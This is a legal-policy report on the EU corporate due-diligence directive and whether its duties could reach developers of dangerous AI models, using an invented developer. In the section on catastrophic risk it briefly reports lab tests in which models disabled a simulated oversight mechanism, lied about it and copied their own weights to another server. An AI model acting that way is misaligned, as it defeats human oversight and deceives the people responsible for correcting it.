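# EU corporate due-diligence law and the risks of advanced AI

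## Company duties in EU law and the risks of advanced AI

European Union law on corporate due diligence requires very large companies to identify the harm their business does to people and the environment, and to prevent, stop or remedy it. The main law is *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). A companion law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022, requires large companies to publish reports on related subjects. The EU cut back both laws in February 2026 through the Omnibus I Directive.

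The CSDDD's annex lists protected rights and environmental rules. Most of them concern issues typical of mines, plantations and factories, such as child labour, living wages, mercury and deforestation, and none mentions AI. But much of the directive's wording is general. The right to life comes first in the list of rights, and the severity of a harm depends partly on how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. Some researchers think that the most capable AI systems could help to kill very large numbers of people. Whether the directive obliges the companies that build those systems to address this risk depends on which companies it covers, what it counts as a harm, and which activities a company has to examine.

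### How a directive becomes national law

An EU directive binds member states to a result but lets them choose the form and methods, so each country has to write the rules into its own law, a step called transposition. An EU regulation, such as the AI Act (the EU's general law on artificial intelligence), binds companies directly once it applies. The EU's Court of Justice has held since the 1980s that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private party. If a member state fails to transpose the CSDDD, its authorities therefore cannot simply enforce the directive's text against a company.

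The wording of the CSDDD reflects this two-stage design. Its central article begins "Member States shall ensure that companies conduct", and most of the other duties take the same form. National parliaments may not adopt general rules that diverge from the directive's on the core of due diligence, such as how a company identifies and ranks harms. They have more freedom on other matters, and may also adopt more specific rules for particular products, services or situations.

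Member states have until 26 July 2028 to adopt their laws and must apply them from 26 July 2029. *Directive (EU) 2025/794 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) first delayed both dates by a year, to July 2027 for adopting the laws and July 2028 for the first companies' duties, according to the accounting firm Forvis Mazars in *Publication in the OJEU of the ‘Stop the clock’ Directive*. The 2026 amendment added another year to each. The CSDDD's duties therefore do not yet apply, although some countries, including France and Germany, already have due-diligence laws of their own.

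### Duties of the company and duties of its directors

A company is a legal person that signs contracts, owes taxes and pays fines in its own name, while its directors run it on its behalf. National company law requires directors to manage with care and loyalty. They normally owe these duties to the company, not to employees, customers or strangers whom the business might hurt. If a careless board decision injures a stranger, the stranger usually sues the company. A claim against the directors for bad management belongs to the company, and typically a new board, a liquidator or, in some countries, a group of shareholders can pursue it.

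A legislator who wants companies to do less harm can put a duty on the company or on its directors. A company duty requires the organisation to act, for example by assessing a product's dangers before selling it. If the company fails, an authority fines it or victims sue it, and the company pays. A directors' duty requires particular people to consider something when they make decisions, and they can personally face damages or lose their post. The company duty is probably easier to enforce, because an inspector can more easily see that a risk assessment is missing than that a board weighed a risk badly. The directors' duty applies more directly to the decision itself, which could matter for an AI developer, where a few people at the top may decide whether to train or release a model.

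The CSDDD currently places the duty to conduct due diligence on the company, which can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. If national law holds the company liable for damage the breach caused, it must compensate the victims in full. The European Commission's 2022 proposal also included duties for directors, but the legislators dropped them from the final text. A company that has paid a fine may still have a claim against the directors who let the breach happen, but only under national company law.

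### Where due diligence comes from

In commerce, due diligence means checking for risks to oneself before buying a business. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed on 16 June 2011, shifted the focus to risks to the people a business might harm. The principles give states a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies when either fails. "Responsibility" is a weaker term than "duty", and the principles create no new obligations under international law. Legal liability remains largely a matter for national law.

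Under the UN principles, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on the findings, track whether its response works and communicate what it has done. It should repeat the assessment before a new activity, before a major decision such as a product launch, and periodically. It may do all this as part of its ordinary risk management, provided that it looks beyond risks to the company itself. The responsibility applies to companies of every size, and the effort should grow with the severity of the possible harm. Severity depends on the harm's scale, its scope and how far it can be remedied.

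How much the company should do also depends on its involvement. Take a clothing brand:

- If the brand's own dye works poisons a river, the brand causes the harm and should stop it.
- If it cuts delivery times so sharply that a supplier can meet them only by forcing overtime, it contributes. It should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the supplier's conduct, to reduce whatever harm remains.
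- If a supplier hands embroidery to children in breach of its contract, the brand may have done nothing to bring this about, yet the harm is directly linked to its products through a business relationship. The brand should use the leverage it has, try to gain more if that is too little, and consider leaving if neither works, after asking whether its departure would hurt people further.

A company's omissions count as well as its acts. The company should also help to repair harm it caused or contributed to, but it is not expected to do so for harm to which it is merely linked.

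The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, added the same approach to its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, also in 2011. The Guidelines, which date from 1976, are recommendations from governments to companies and, like the UN principles, carry no fines. They extend due diligence beyond human rights to subjects such as the environment and bribery, and each participating government runs a contact point that handles complaints.

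Over the following decade, France, Germany, Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland passed binding laws that differed widely in scope and enforcement. *The EU Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence (CSDDD)* (Bueno, Bernaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the EU directive as a political compromise and a response to the resulting need for legal certainty. According to the paper, the directive's due-diligence process broadly follows the UN and OECD texts but departs from them in places. Under those texts, a company should examine its whole value chain, including customers, whereas the CSDDD covers a narrower "chain of activities".

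The CSDDD also changes the terms for a company's involvement in harm. It distinguishes harm caused by the company alone, jointly with a subsidiary or business partner, or only by a business partner. Bueno and colleagues think that these categories should follow the international ones, but the two sets don't match exactly. A company that makes someone else's wrongdoing easier may well contribute to it in the UN sense, yet a court could hesitate to call that joint causation. Much of the concern about AI misuse is about this kind of help.

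The commentary on the UN principles also says that company law is unclear about what companies and their officers may do for human rights, let alone what they must do, and calls on states to give better guidance. A due-diligence duty on the company resolves part of this problem, but leaves open what an individual director owes, and to whom.

### Three cases of catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables death or damage on a very large scale, through misuse or loss of human control. The concern centres on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The broadest review of the evidence is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel that includes nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It draws on evidence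 published before December 2025, so its remarks about current systems describe those of 2025.

One case is a person with little training who wants to make a biological weapon and gets the missing knowledge from a model, such as how to obtain, grow or spread a dangerous pathogen. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Evidence on what people can do with such help is mixed. Earlier trials found little or no advantage over an internet search, while a more recent one found substantial assistance. The recent trial used harmless substitute tasks, since researchers can hardly test the dangerous ones for legal and safety reasons. Some experts also argue that equipment,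 regulated materials and complex procedures still stop most novices. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a later review, reports a warning from an international group of experts that better pathogen design by AI is lowering the expertise that misuse requires.

The next risk is a large cyberattack, in which criminals or a state use a model to break into many systems at once, or into ones that people depend on to stay alive, such as hospitals and power grids. Real misuse is better documented here. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. In a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, an AI system working alone found 77% of the software flaws the organisers had planted. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws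 first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. They also found that AI had mostly made familiar attacks faster or larger, so predicting a catastrophe requires extrapolation, though not a far-fetched one.

The last case is loss of control, in which one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues report crude laboratory examples of the ability. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In another test, a model copied what was presented to it as its own code and weights (the numbers that training produces) to a new server. According to the review,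 the systems of 2025 could not yet bring about a real loss of control. Experts disagree sharply about the future. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others dismiss the whole scenario.

A survey of 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), places weapons development, cyber-offence and self-proliferation in a single category of capabilities that could cause mass harm. The AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use the term differently, for the effects of widespread AI use on society, such as lost jobs.

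### An invented developer

Each part of the law can be tested on the same invented company, a US business with 4,000 employees and a yearly turnover of EUR 2 billion in the EU. It trains a general-purpose model, uses it internally to write software and run research, and sells online access to it. Customers send requests and receive answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. The company is a developer because it trains the model, and also a deployer because it uses the model in its own business.

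The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) applies only to companies above a certain size, and it measures the size of non-EU companies differently from that of EU companies. Each of the 27 member states implements the directive through its own law, so the law that applies to a company depends on its location. A non-EU company with a branch in only one member state, such as Ireland, comes under that state's law. If it has no branch in the EU, or has branches in several member states, it comes under the law of the member state where it earns the most revenue.

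In the weapon case, a subscriber gets past the model's filters and obtains help with a pathogen. In the cyberattack case, a criminal group buys access under false names. Someone outside the company commits the final act in both cases, so under the UN principles the developer's position would depend largely on what it knew and failed to do. If it sold access after its own tests had shown that the filters failed, it seems to have contributed to the harm, but if a skilled attacker defeated strong safeguards, it may only be linked to the harm. Loss of control could occur without a customer, beginning before any release with a copy of the model that the company's own researchers are running. In that case, the company would most naturally count as having caused the harm under the UN principles.

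### Dates of the main acts

- 23 February 2022: the European Commission proposes a due-diligence directive, with duties for directors.
- 13 June 2024: the European Parliament and the Council sign the CSDDD, without those directors' duties.
- 14 April 2025: Directive (EU) 2025/794 postpones the CSDDD by one year.
- 24 February 2026: the Omnibus I Directive narrows the CSDDD and the CSRD, with effect from 18 March 2026.

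## The dropped proposal to redefine directors' duties

The idea of changing directors' duties came from EU policy on finance. ECGI (2020), a corporate governance research institute, traces it to an expert group on sustainable finance that the European Commission set up at the end of 2016. The group reported in January 2018, and in March the Commission published a ten-point action plan. The tenth point was to foster "sustainable corporate governance" and reduce short-termism in capital markets, which means taking quick gains that lead to larger losses later.

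In February 2019 the Commission asked the EU's financial supervisors whether the financial sector was putting undue short-term pressure on companies. It also commissioned a study of company law from the accounting firm EY and published it on 31 July 2020. On the same day the Commission released a first outline of a law it expected to propose in 2021, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to promote more sustainable corporate governance in EU*.

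### What EY measured

EY's *Study on directors' duties and sustainable corporate governance* (2020) collected the 1992–2018 accounts of 4,719 companies listed in 15 member states and the UK. It also compared the law of 12 member states and consulted 128 companies, investors, officials and other interested parties. The study's ten business sectors included clothing, oil and telecommunications, but not software.

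EY looked for short-termism by comparing what companies invested with what they paid shareholders through dividends and buybacks (purchases of their own shares). It reasoned that a company can use its net income (the profit left after all expenses) either to pay shareholders or to invest in future earnings, so higher payouts leave less for research, training and equipment. A company with a net income of EUR 100 million that pays EUR 30 million in dividends and spends EUR 20 million on buybacks has a payout ratio of 50%.

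Among profitable companies, this ratio rose from about 17% in 1992 to 59% in 2001, then fluctuated without a clear trend. Capital expenditure, such as spending on plant and equipment, fell from 8–9% of revenue in the late 1990s to almost 6% in 2018. Research spending also fell slightly as a share of revenue. EY concluded that listed companies in the EU tended to put shareholders' short-term benefit ahead of the company's long-term interests, and that company law contributed to this.

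EY acknowledged that no threshold shows when a short-term focus becomes excessive, and that it had found few empirical studies of the long-term effects. In its own figures, most of the rise in the payout ratio occurred in the 1990s, so they are weak evidence of a problem that was still growing two decades later.

EY's study listed seven causes of short-termism, beginning with a narrow reading of directors' duties that favours shareholders. EY rated a binding EU definition of those duties above an awareness campaign or a recommendation to member states. Under its definition, directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the company's interests more than five to ten years ahead and against those of employees, customers, the environment and society. EY also suggested letting people other than shareholders sue directors who breached their duties.

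### The dispute over the evidence

Critics had until 8 October 2020 to submit comments on the study, each limited to 4,000 characters (European Company Law Experts Group, 2020). Many published longer versions elsewhere. *The European Commission's Sustainable Corporate Governance Report* (Roe, Spamann and colleagues, 2021), by four Harvard professors, is one of the most detailed.

Critics objected first to EY's use of gross payouts, which leave out the money that shareholders put into companies by buying new shares. Between 1992 and 2019, EU companies paid out about EUR 3.2 trillion, or 58% of their net income, but listed companies also raised EUR 2.5 trillion by issuing shares, which reduces the net payout to 13%. The 13% figure probably makes the critics' case look stronger than it is, because in almost every year up to 2001 companies took in more from shareholders than they paid out, a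 pattern that Roe and colleagues themselves call unsustainable. For 2010 to 2019, they put gross payouts at 63% of net income and net payouts at 36%, so companies still kept most of their profit on the net measure.

Net income is also a poor measure of what a company could invest, because accountants have usually deducted research costs already. Suppose the company in the example above spends another EUR 20 million on research and keeps its payouts the same. Leaving tax aside, its net income falls to EUR 80 million and its payout ratio rises from 50% to 62.5%. By EY's measure, the company is now more short-termist, even though it is investing more in research.

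EY's figures on research spending came from 475 companies, all profitable. Roe and colleagues argue that research at loss-making companies is among the best signs of a healthy capital market, since investors are funding work that may pay off only later. In a complete sample, they found that capital expenditure and research spending both rose as a share of revenue over the period. EY's research sample would have excluded an AI developer that loses money, pays no dividends and spends everything it raises on training models. Judged by payouts alone, such a company would appear to be focused on the long term, however dangerous its products were.

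Roe and colleagues argue that EY's study confused short-termism with externalities, which are costs that a decision imposes on people other than those who make it. In EY's figures, oil and gas is among the sectors with the highest payouts, so by EY's logic the industry should pay out less and invest more, perhaps in drilling. They also cite tax avoidance, which EY listed among the consequences of short-termism, although companies often plan it years ahead and pay heavily upfront to save tax later.

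The distinction also affects who should act. Short-termism mainly hurts the company itself, so its owners have a reason to correct it. They have much less reason to correct harm to strangers, and Roe and colleagues accept that the case for EU regulation of such harm is strong. Most of the damage from an AI-assisted pandemic would be an externality, whether the pandemic happened a week or ten years after the model's release, so longer planning horizons alone would not make the developer treat the deaths as its own loss.

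The critics also accused EY of selective reading. Roe and colleagues counted at least 75 empirical studies of short-termism in economics and finance journals since 2008, about half of which found no evidence of it. EY cited very few of them, and only ones that found a problem. The European Company Law Experts Group reported similar complaints from other academics. Ohnemus (2020), who directed a corporate governance centre at Copenhagen Business School, found "serious and systematic flaws" in EY's study. In *Sustainable Corporate Governance*, Hansen (2020), a law professor at the University of Copenhagen, saw the dispute as mainly about how the EU would make law after Brexit. Edmans and Thomsen warned in *Call for Reflection on Sustainable Corporate Governance* (April 2021) that the EU might legislate without properly considering the objections.

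Some evidence also counted against the proposal. Many US states have "constituency statutes", which generally allow directors to consider employees, customers and others besides shareholders. Roe and colleagues cite research that compared companies in states with and without such laws and found no measurable effect on operating performance. But operating performance is a poor measure of harm to outsiders, and permission to consider other groups is weaker than a duty to consider them. Still, another study they cite found that corporate leaders used this freedom to bargain for shareholders, executives and directors, but not for other groups.

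Supporters of the reform mostly pointed to the consequences of doing nothing. Board Agenda's *Business leaders issue warning on governance rules and sustainability* (2021) quotes Richard Howitt, a former member of the European Parliament, who found it odd that critics cared more about how the study defined short-termism than about its "devastating consequences". Board Agenda also reported on an open letter in which business figures, including former Unilever chief executive Paul Polman, argued that corporate governance would work against sustainability goals until it was reformed. In May 2021 a group of NGOs defended the plans against business associations and Nordic governments, according to CDSB's *NGOs support the European Commission's commitment to present an initiative* (2021).

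Howitt's reply does not make the payout figures more reliable, but it has some merit. If the real concern is harm to outsiders, the case for a law never depended on those figures. However, EY had chosen its remedies to fix a different problem, and nobody had shown that a broader duty for directors would reduce harm to outsiders.

### The Commission's internal reviewers

The Commission's later public consultation drew more than 500,000 responses, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *High stakes for the future of European sustainable corporate governance*. By then due diligence had become a large part of the initiative. Bueno and colleagues recount that in March 2021 the European Parliament recommended a due diligence directive that would cover all large companies and some smaller ones.

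The plan also had to pass the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a body of Commission officials and outside experts that reviews the evidence for major proposals. The Board gave negative opinions in May and November 2021. It found the description of the problem vague and saw no convincing evidence that EU companies, especially smaller ones, were failing to take sustainability into account. It also criticised the choice of policy options and the assessment of costs and benefits. The Board objected that the Commission had not shown why it needed to regulate directors' duties on top of a due-diligence duty for companies.

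This last objection was harder to answer than a complaint about data. Directors already have to ensure that their company obeys the law, so they would have to ensure that it met a due-diligence duty anyway. A separate duty on directors would add something only if it changed decisions that due diligence did not cover, or exposed directors to a penalty they took seriously.

After a second negative opinion, the Commission could proceed only by a political decision, and it did so. In a letter to its president on 20 December 2021, nine signatories from NGOs and other organisations described the reform as at risk (Asin, Gregor and Bloomer, 2021, *Open Letter to EU Commission President*). The proposal that followed on 23 February 2022 was much narrower than EY's recommendations. The same day, the climate think tank E3G complained in *EU Sustainable Corporate Governance doesn’t truly address directors’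 duties* that the Commission had mostly given up its plans for directors under pressure from industry and national governments.

### Three provisions on directors

Three provisions on directors remained, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)71* (2022) reproduces their text.

Article 25, on the directors' duty of care, would have required directors to take into account the consequences of their decisions for sustainability matters when "fulfilling their duty to act in the best interest of the company". These included, where applicable, consequences for human rights, climate change and the environment in the short, medium and long term. Directors would still have owed their duty to the company. The requirement was weaker than the balancing of competing interests that EY had wanted, because a director could consider harm to outsiders carefully and still accept it. The article's second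 paragraph extended each country's existing rules on breach of directors' duties to this requirement.

Article 26 would have required directors to put the company's due diligence in place and oversee it, with due consideration for input from stakeholders and civil society. They would also have had to take steps to adapt the corporate strategy to the harms the company identified. These duties were more concrete than those in Article 25, so breaches would probably have been easier to prove.

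The proposal required the largest companies to adopt a climate plan, and Article 15(3) required them, when setting directors' variable pay, to consider whether they had met their climate obligations. This applied only if that pay already depended on a director's contribution to the company's strategy, long-term interests and sustainability, so it did not affect companies that paid their directors a fixed salary.

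The proposal defined "director" broadly, covering members of a company's administrative, management and supervisory bodies, its chief executive, and anyone else who performed similar functions. This could have included a founder who ran the company in practice but held no formal seat. However, the new supervisory authorities would have checked most of the due-diligence steps and the climate plan but none of these three provisions, leaving their enforcement to national company law.

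### How the provisions disappeared

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 1 December 2022 and deleted all three provisions. Many governments thought Article 25 interfered inappropriately with national law on the duty of care, and feared it would undermine directors' duty to act in the company's best interest. The Council deleted Article 26 to respect the different ways countries and companies organise their boards. It considered directors' pay mainly a matter for the company and its shareholders.

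The objection that boards differ across Europe has some basis. Germany separates the managers from a supervisory board on which employees often sit, so a single rule about who oversees due diligence could fit badly there. The fear about the company's best interest is harder to reconcile with the text, since Article 25 expressly kept the directors' duty to act in that interest. It makes more sense as a worry about litigation, because a shareholder who disliked a decision could have searched the records for a consequence that the directors had failed to discuss.

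On 1 June 2023, Parliament instead voted to keep Article 25 but delete Article 26, which would have left directors with a general duty to consider harm but no specific duty to run the process for finding it. It also voted to strengthen the pay rule by requiring companies with more than 1,000 employees on average to link part of their directors' variable pay to the climate plan.

The deal that negotiators reached on 14 December 2023 contained neither Article 25 nor Article 26. The Council's 2022 objections are probably the best evidence of why, since Parliament had itself given up one of the two articles. The deal kept a weaker provision on financial incentives for climate plans, but governments continued to demand concessions, and that provision was removed before they approved the directive on 15 March 2024.

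### A board decides whether to release a dangerous model

Suppose the invented developer's own tests show that its new model gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, and that users can get past the filters. The board can release the model now or spend six months on better safeguards while a competitor launches first. Assume for now that the company is French and large enough for the 2022 proposal to cover it.

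Even without Article 25, the developer's directors could not simply ignore the test results. Sinnig and Zetzsche (2025), in *The EU’s Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, explain that directors must consider risks to the company's own business and, under some national laws, harm to others that could damage its reputation or sales. Most company laws do not require directors to consider other harm to third parties. The board must therefore already consider the risk that a release could ruin the developer.

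A company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early AI release carries a one in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that does EUR 1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is EUR 1 billion, but if the company is worth EUR 50 billion, its own expected loss is only EUR 50 million. If releasing early brings in an extra EUR 200 million, directors who look only at the company's finances have a reason to go ahead, although the expected damage to everyone is five times the gain.

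Article 25 would have required directors to consider the whole EUR 1 billion, and to consider the possible deaths, including deaths years after the release, as a consequence for human rights. A director might have argued that misuse of a model was not a "sustainability matter", a term missing from the proposal's list of definitions, but the express mention of human rights makes this argument weak. The board could still have released the model after considering the danger. It would probably have complied if it had read a fair summary of the tests, discussed it seriously and approved the release with a few more filters.

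Article 26 might have been more useful here. If the company's due diligence had identified the pathogen risk as a harm that the law covered, the directors would have had to take steps to adapt the corporate strategy to it. Approving the launch plan unchanged would then have been difficult to defend.

#### Who could have sued

Article 25 created no new claimants, so any claim would usually have belonged to the company. The proposal left out EY's idea of letting other stakeholders go to court. Before the release, hardly anyone would have had both the right to sue and a reason to. The board would not sue itself, many shareholders would expect to profit, and the company would have suffered no loss to claim damages for.

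After a catastrophe, a liquidator might have sued the directors for the company's losses, but their personal wealth and insurance would have covered very little of the total. People harmed by the model could have tried to sue the company under a separate article on civil liability if it had failed in its duties to prevent or end harm. Article 25 gave them no claim against the directors, although national negligence law might have.

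#### How judges would have treated the decision

Courts in many countries avoid second-guessing directors' business decisions, a practice known as the business judgment rule. Some countries reach a similar result by making claims against directors hard to bring. German law, for example, protects a director who could reasonably believe that they were acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. Roe and colleagues defend this restraint, arguing that judges know less about the business than directors do and look back at a decision after it has gone wrong, so strict liability for mistakes could push companies towards projects that are too safe. They also cite 2006 research that put the risk of outside directors paying damages with their own money close to zero in seven countries, including France and Germany.

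A board that had studied the tests before approving the release would therefore have had a strong defence. A board that told staff not to send the results, or voted without reading them, would have been much more exposed, because it would have made no informed judgment for a court to respect. In practice, Article 25 would mostly have affected what directors asked for and wrote down. Those records could later have helped victims prove that the company knew of the danger, though directors might have responded by keeping their papers vague.

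The usual argument for courts deferring to boards is weaker when strangers bear the risk. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies and may want each of them to take chances. Someone who dies in a pandemic has no such protection and gets no share of the profits. Roe and colleagues accept that harm to outsiders may call for a different approach from the courts, and criticise EY for not discussing the question. They prefer to regulate most externalities directly. For a dangerous model, this could mean a rule on when a company may release it, so judges would not have to assess the quality of a board's deliberations.

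#### Directors of a US company

The hypothetical developer is a US company, so its directors would have fallen outside Articles 25 and 26, which applied only to directors of companies formed under the law of a member state. The proposal's due-diligence duty did extend to foreign companies with more than EUR 150 million of turnover in the EU, so the directive would have covered the developer while its board remained subject to US law. This followed a common legal practice of letting the law of the place of incorporation, such as Delaware, govern directors' duties.

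If the developer ran its EU sales through an Irish subsidiary with more than 500 employees and a turnover above EUR 150 million, Article 25 would have required the subsidiary's directors to consider the danger before selling the model to European customers. But the parent's board would still have decided whether to release it elsewhere, and could normally have replaced the Irish directors if they refused to cooperate. A claimant might have argued that a US executive who ran the subsidiary in practice counted as one of its directors under the broad definition. Even then, Article 25 would have covered only that executive's decisions for the Irish company.

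Unlike the other two, Article 15(3) also covered companies formed outside the EU. It could probably have affected directors' bonuses at the US parent, but only in relation to the climate.

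## How the due-diligence duty works and is enforced

Without the provisions on directors, the CSDDD depends on the company's own duties. Articles 5 to 16 cover what the company must do about harm, and Articles 24 to 30 cover most of the enforcement. The drafters mainly had supply chains in mind, so the rules are easiest to understand through a supply-chain case.

Suppose the national laws already apply and the invented AI developer buys its servers from a manufacturer with 3,000 employees. 800 migrant workers at the manufacturer's factory each borrowed EUR 4,000 to pay a recruiter, and the factory keeps their passports until they repay the debt. This is probably forced labour under the directive's annex, which defines it as work that someone is made to do under threat of a penalty and has not offered to do voluntarily, and gives debt bondage as an example. The developer needs the servers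 to provide its service, so the factory is part of the supply chain that the directive covers.

### Effort rather than a guaranteed result

Most of the steps require companies to take "appropriate measures". The European Union's amended text defines these as measures that can address the harm effectively, in proportion to its severity and likelihood, and that are reasonably available to the company. What is appropriate also depends on the circumstances of the case.

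The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret it, describe its main duties as "obligations of means". Doctors have this kind of obligation, since they owe patients competent treatment but not a cure. The Council of the European Union's 2024 text gives harm resulting from state intervention as an example of harm that a company might be unable to stop. The developer could therefore comply with the law even if the forced labour continued, as long as it had done what it reasonably could.

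A measure must be capable of working, so a supplier's signature on a code of conduct would not be enough if nobody checked what happened afterwards. The duty also covers harm that the company should have found, so missing it through a careless search is no defence. However, if a supplier refuses to provide information and the company cannot legally compel it to, the authority cannot hold the missing information against the company, though the company must be able to explain why it is missing and keep trying to get it.

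The same test would apply to a dangerous model, assuming for now that the directive covers the danger. The possible number of deaths would raise the effort required, while a low probability would reduce it. The developer could postpone the release without any new science, which would weaken any argument that no adequate measure is available because nobody knows how to build filters that always work. It is harder to say whether a measure that costs months of revenue is "reasonably available", and the directive contains no formula for weighing that cost against the harm.

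### Finding the harm

Article 7 requires the company to build due diligence into its policies and risk management. It must write a due-diligence policy after consulting its employees and their representatives. The policy includes a code of conduct for the company, its subsidiaries and its business partners, and describes how the company checks compliance with the code. The developer's code might prohibit suppliers from keeping workers' passports or charging workers for their jobs. The company must review the policy at least every 24 months, and update it without undue delay after a significant change.

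Under Article 8, a company begins its search for harm with scoping, using information reasonably available to it to identify the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. This covers its own operations, its subsidiaries and the relevant activities of its partners. According to the recitals of the Omnibus I Directive (*Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026), scoping will generally not involve sending questionnaires to suppliers. The developer could start with published reports on migrant labour in electronics factories and conclude that server assembly needs a closer look.

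The developer then assesses the areas it has identified in depth, to find out what the harm is, who suffers it and why. It may ask a business partner only for information it needs. If the partner has fewer than 5,000 employees, as the manufacturer does, the developer may ask only when it cannot reasonably get the information another way. Public sources are unlikely to show what each worker owes a recruiter, so the developer could probably ask the manufacturer. It could also interview workers or use an independent auditor.

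The relevant factory might be several steps further away, making a component for the company that supplies the manufacturer. In a 2021 speech quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, John Ruggie, who led the work on the UN principles, argued that a company should go wherever its due diligence finds a serious risk, whether in the second layer of suppliers or the twelfth. He thought it was a mistake to ask how many layers down a company must go. The CSDDD partly follows Ruggie's approach by covering indirect partners. But where harms in several areas are equally likely or equally severe, the company may first assess the areas that involve its direct partners.

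Read literally, the "or" in that rule would let a company start with its direct partners when two harms are equally likely, even if the more distant harm is much worse. This would fit badly with the general instruction to look where harm is most likely and most severe, so an authority should probably read the option narrowly.

According to the Omnibus I recitals, a company may comply in full and still fail to discover some harm, in which case it would face no penalty under the directive. This is reasonable for a business with thousands of suppliers, but an AI developer would have more trouble relying on it for its own model, which it controls and can test. The developer's own test results are information available to it. If scoping had pointed to biological misuse, a decision not to run the relevant tests would be hard to reconcile with the duty to assess that area in depth.

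### Deciding what comes first

Article 9 allows a company to rank harms only if it cannot fully deal with all of them at once. It must rank them by severity and likelihood. Under the 2024 recitals, the company should ignore its influence over the partner, its own involvement, its closeness to the partner and its potential liability. The developer therefore could not use the factory's distance, or the low chance that the workers would sue, as a reason to put the forced labour at the bottom of its list.

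The directive doesn't explain how to compare a severe but unlikely harm with a milder one that is certain. The 800 workers are already suffering. If a model release carries a one in 1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the expected number of deaths is 10,000, but the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. A company would put the pandemic first if it multiplied severity by likelihood, but the factory first if it looked mainly at likelihood. The UN principles favour acting first on the harms that are most severe or that delay would make irreversible, which would put the pandemic near the top.

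The developer would seldom have to choose between the factory and the filters, because its purchasing staff can work on one while its engineers work on the other. The law allows ranking only where doing both isn't feasible. A company that ranks its harms properly faces no penalty merely for not yet addressing a less significant one. This protection would not help a developer that ranked a possible pandemic below its other problems without a good reason.

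### Preventing and ending the harm

Article 10 covers harm that may happen, and Article 11 covers harm that is already happening. Both apply to the factory. The developer must try to end the forced labour of the current workers, or reduce it as far as possible if it can't be ended immediately. The developer must also try to prevent the factory from recruiting others in the same way.

The developer's obligations depend partly on its role in the harm. If it ordered 20,000 servers for delivery in six weeks, and the manufacturer could meet the deadline only by using indebted workers, the two may have caused the harm jointly. Under the UN principles, the developer would be contributing to the harm. The CSDDD uses different wording, and the 2024 recitals clear up some of the doubt about what it means. Under the recitals, a company jointly causes harm if it substantially facilitates the harm or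 gives a business partner an incentive to cause it, though a trivial contribution isn't enough. This also applies if people outside the chain of activities help cause the harm. A developer could still dispute whether someone who misuses its model is a business partner.

The measures the developer might take include:

- a corrective action plan with deadlines, such as the return of all passports within a week and repayment of the recruitment fees within six months;
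- a contractual promise from the manufacturer to follow the plan, with checks on whether it does;
- longer delivery times, if the developer's own orders are part of the problem;
- cooperation with the factory's other customers, within the limits of competition law, if the developer buys too little to influence it alone.

If the partner were a small or medium-sized company, the developer might also have to provide training, or financial support if compliance costs could bankrupt the partner.

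Both articles also require companies, where relevant, to make necessary changes to their business plans, overall strategies and operations, including design and distribution practices. According to the Council's 2024 recitals, companies should make such changes both before and after a product is made. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the duty for AI, because it applies to decisions about the product itself. A developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, restrict a capability to customers it has checked, or delay a launch. It could also spend more on security, since the articles require necessary investment in facilities and infrastructure.

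However, neither list expressly requires a company to abandon a product. The company's duty under Article 10 is to prevent harm, or to mitigate it adequately if prevention is impossible or not immediately possible. A strict authority could point out that prevention is always possible for an unreleased model. The developer could answer that this reasoning would bar companies from selling anything dangerous, which goes well beyond a duty of effort. The proportionality test seems to allow a middle position, in which a company must hold back a model only if the danger is grave and no lesser measure would reduce it enough.

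#### Suspending a supplier

If the other measures fail, the developer must stop placing new orders with the manufacturer or extending existing ones, at least in connection with the harm. It must also suspend the relationship for the activities concerned, if the law governing the contract allows it. Member states must make suspension possible in contracts under their own laws, but the developer's purchase contract may well be under the law of a US state or an Asian country. Finally, the developer must adopt an enhanced action plan if the plan can reasonably be expected to succeed. While that expectation lasts, the developer can't be penalised or held liable merely for continuing to deal with the manufacturer.

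Suspension can make things worse for the workers, who may lose their wages and still owe the recruiter if the factory closes. The developer must consider this before suspending, and doesn't have to suspend if the consequences would be manifestly more severe than the forced labour. If it doesn't suspend, it must be ready to justify this to the authority, keep monitoring the factory and regularly reconsider its decision.

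Since the 2026 amendment, a company never has to terminate its relationship with a supplier. The Omnibus I recitals describe a company that suspends a supplier it depends on while still working with it towards a solution. If the problem is forced labour imposed by a government, there may be no solution, and the suspension could continue indefinitely.

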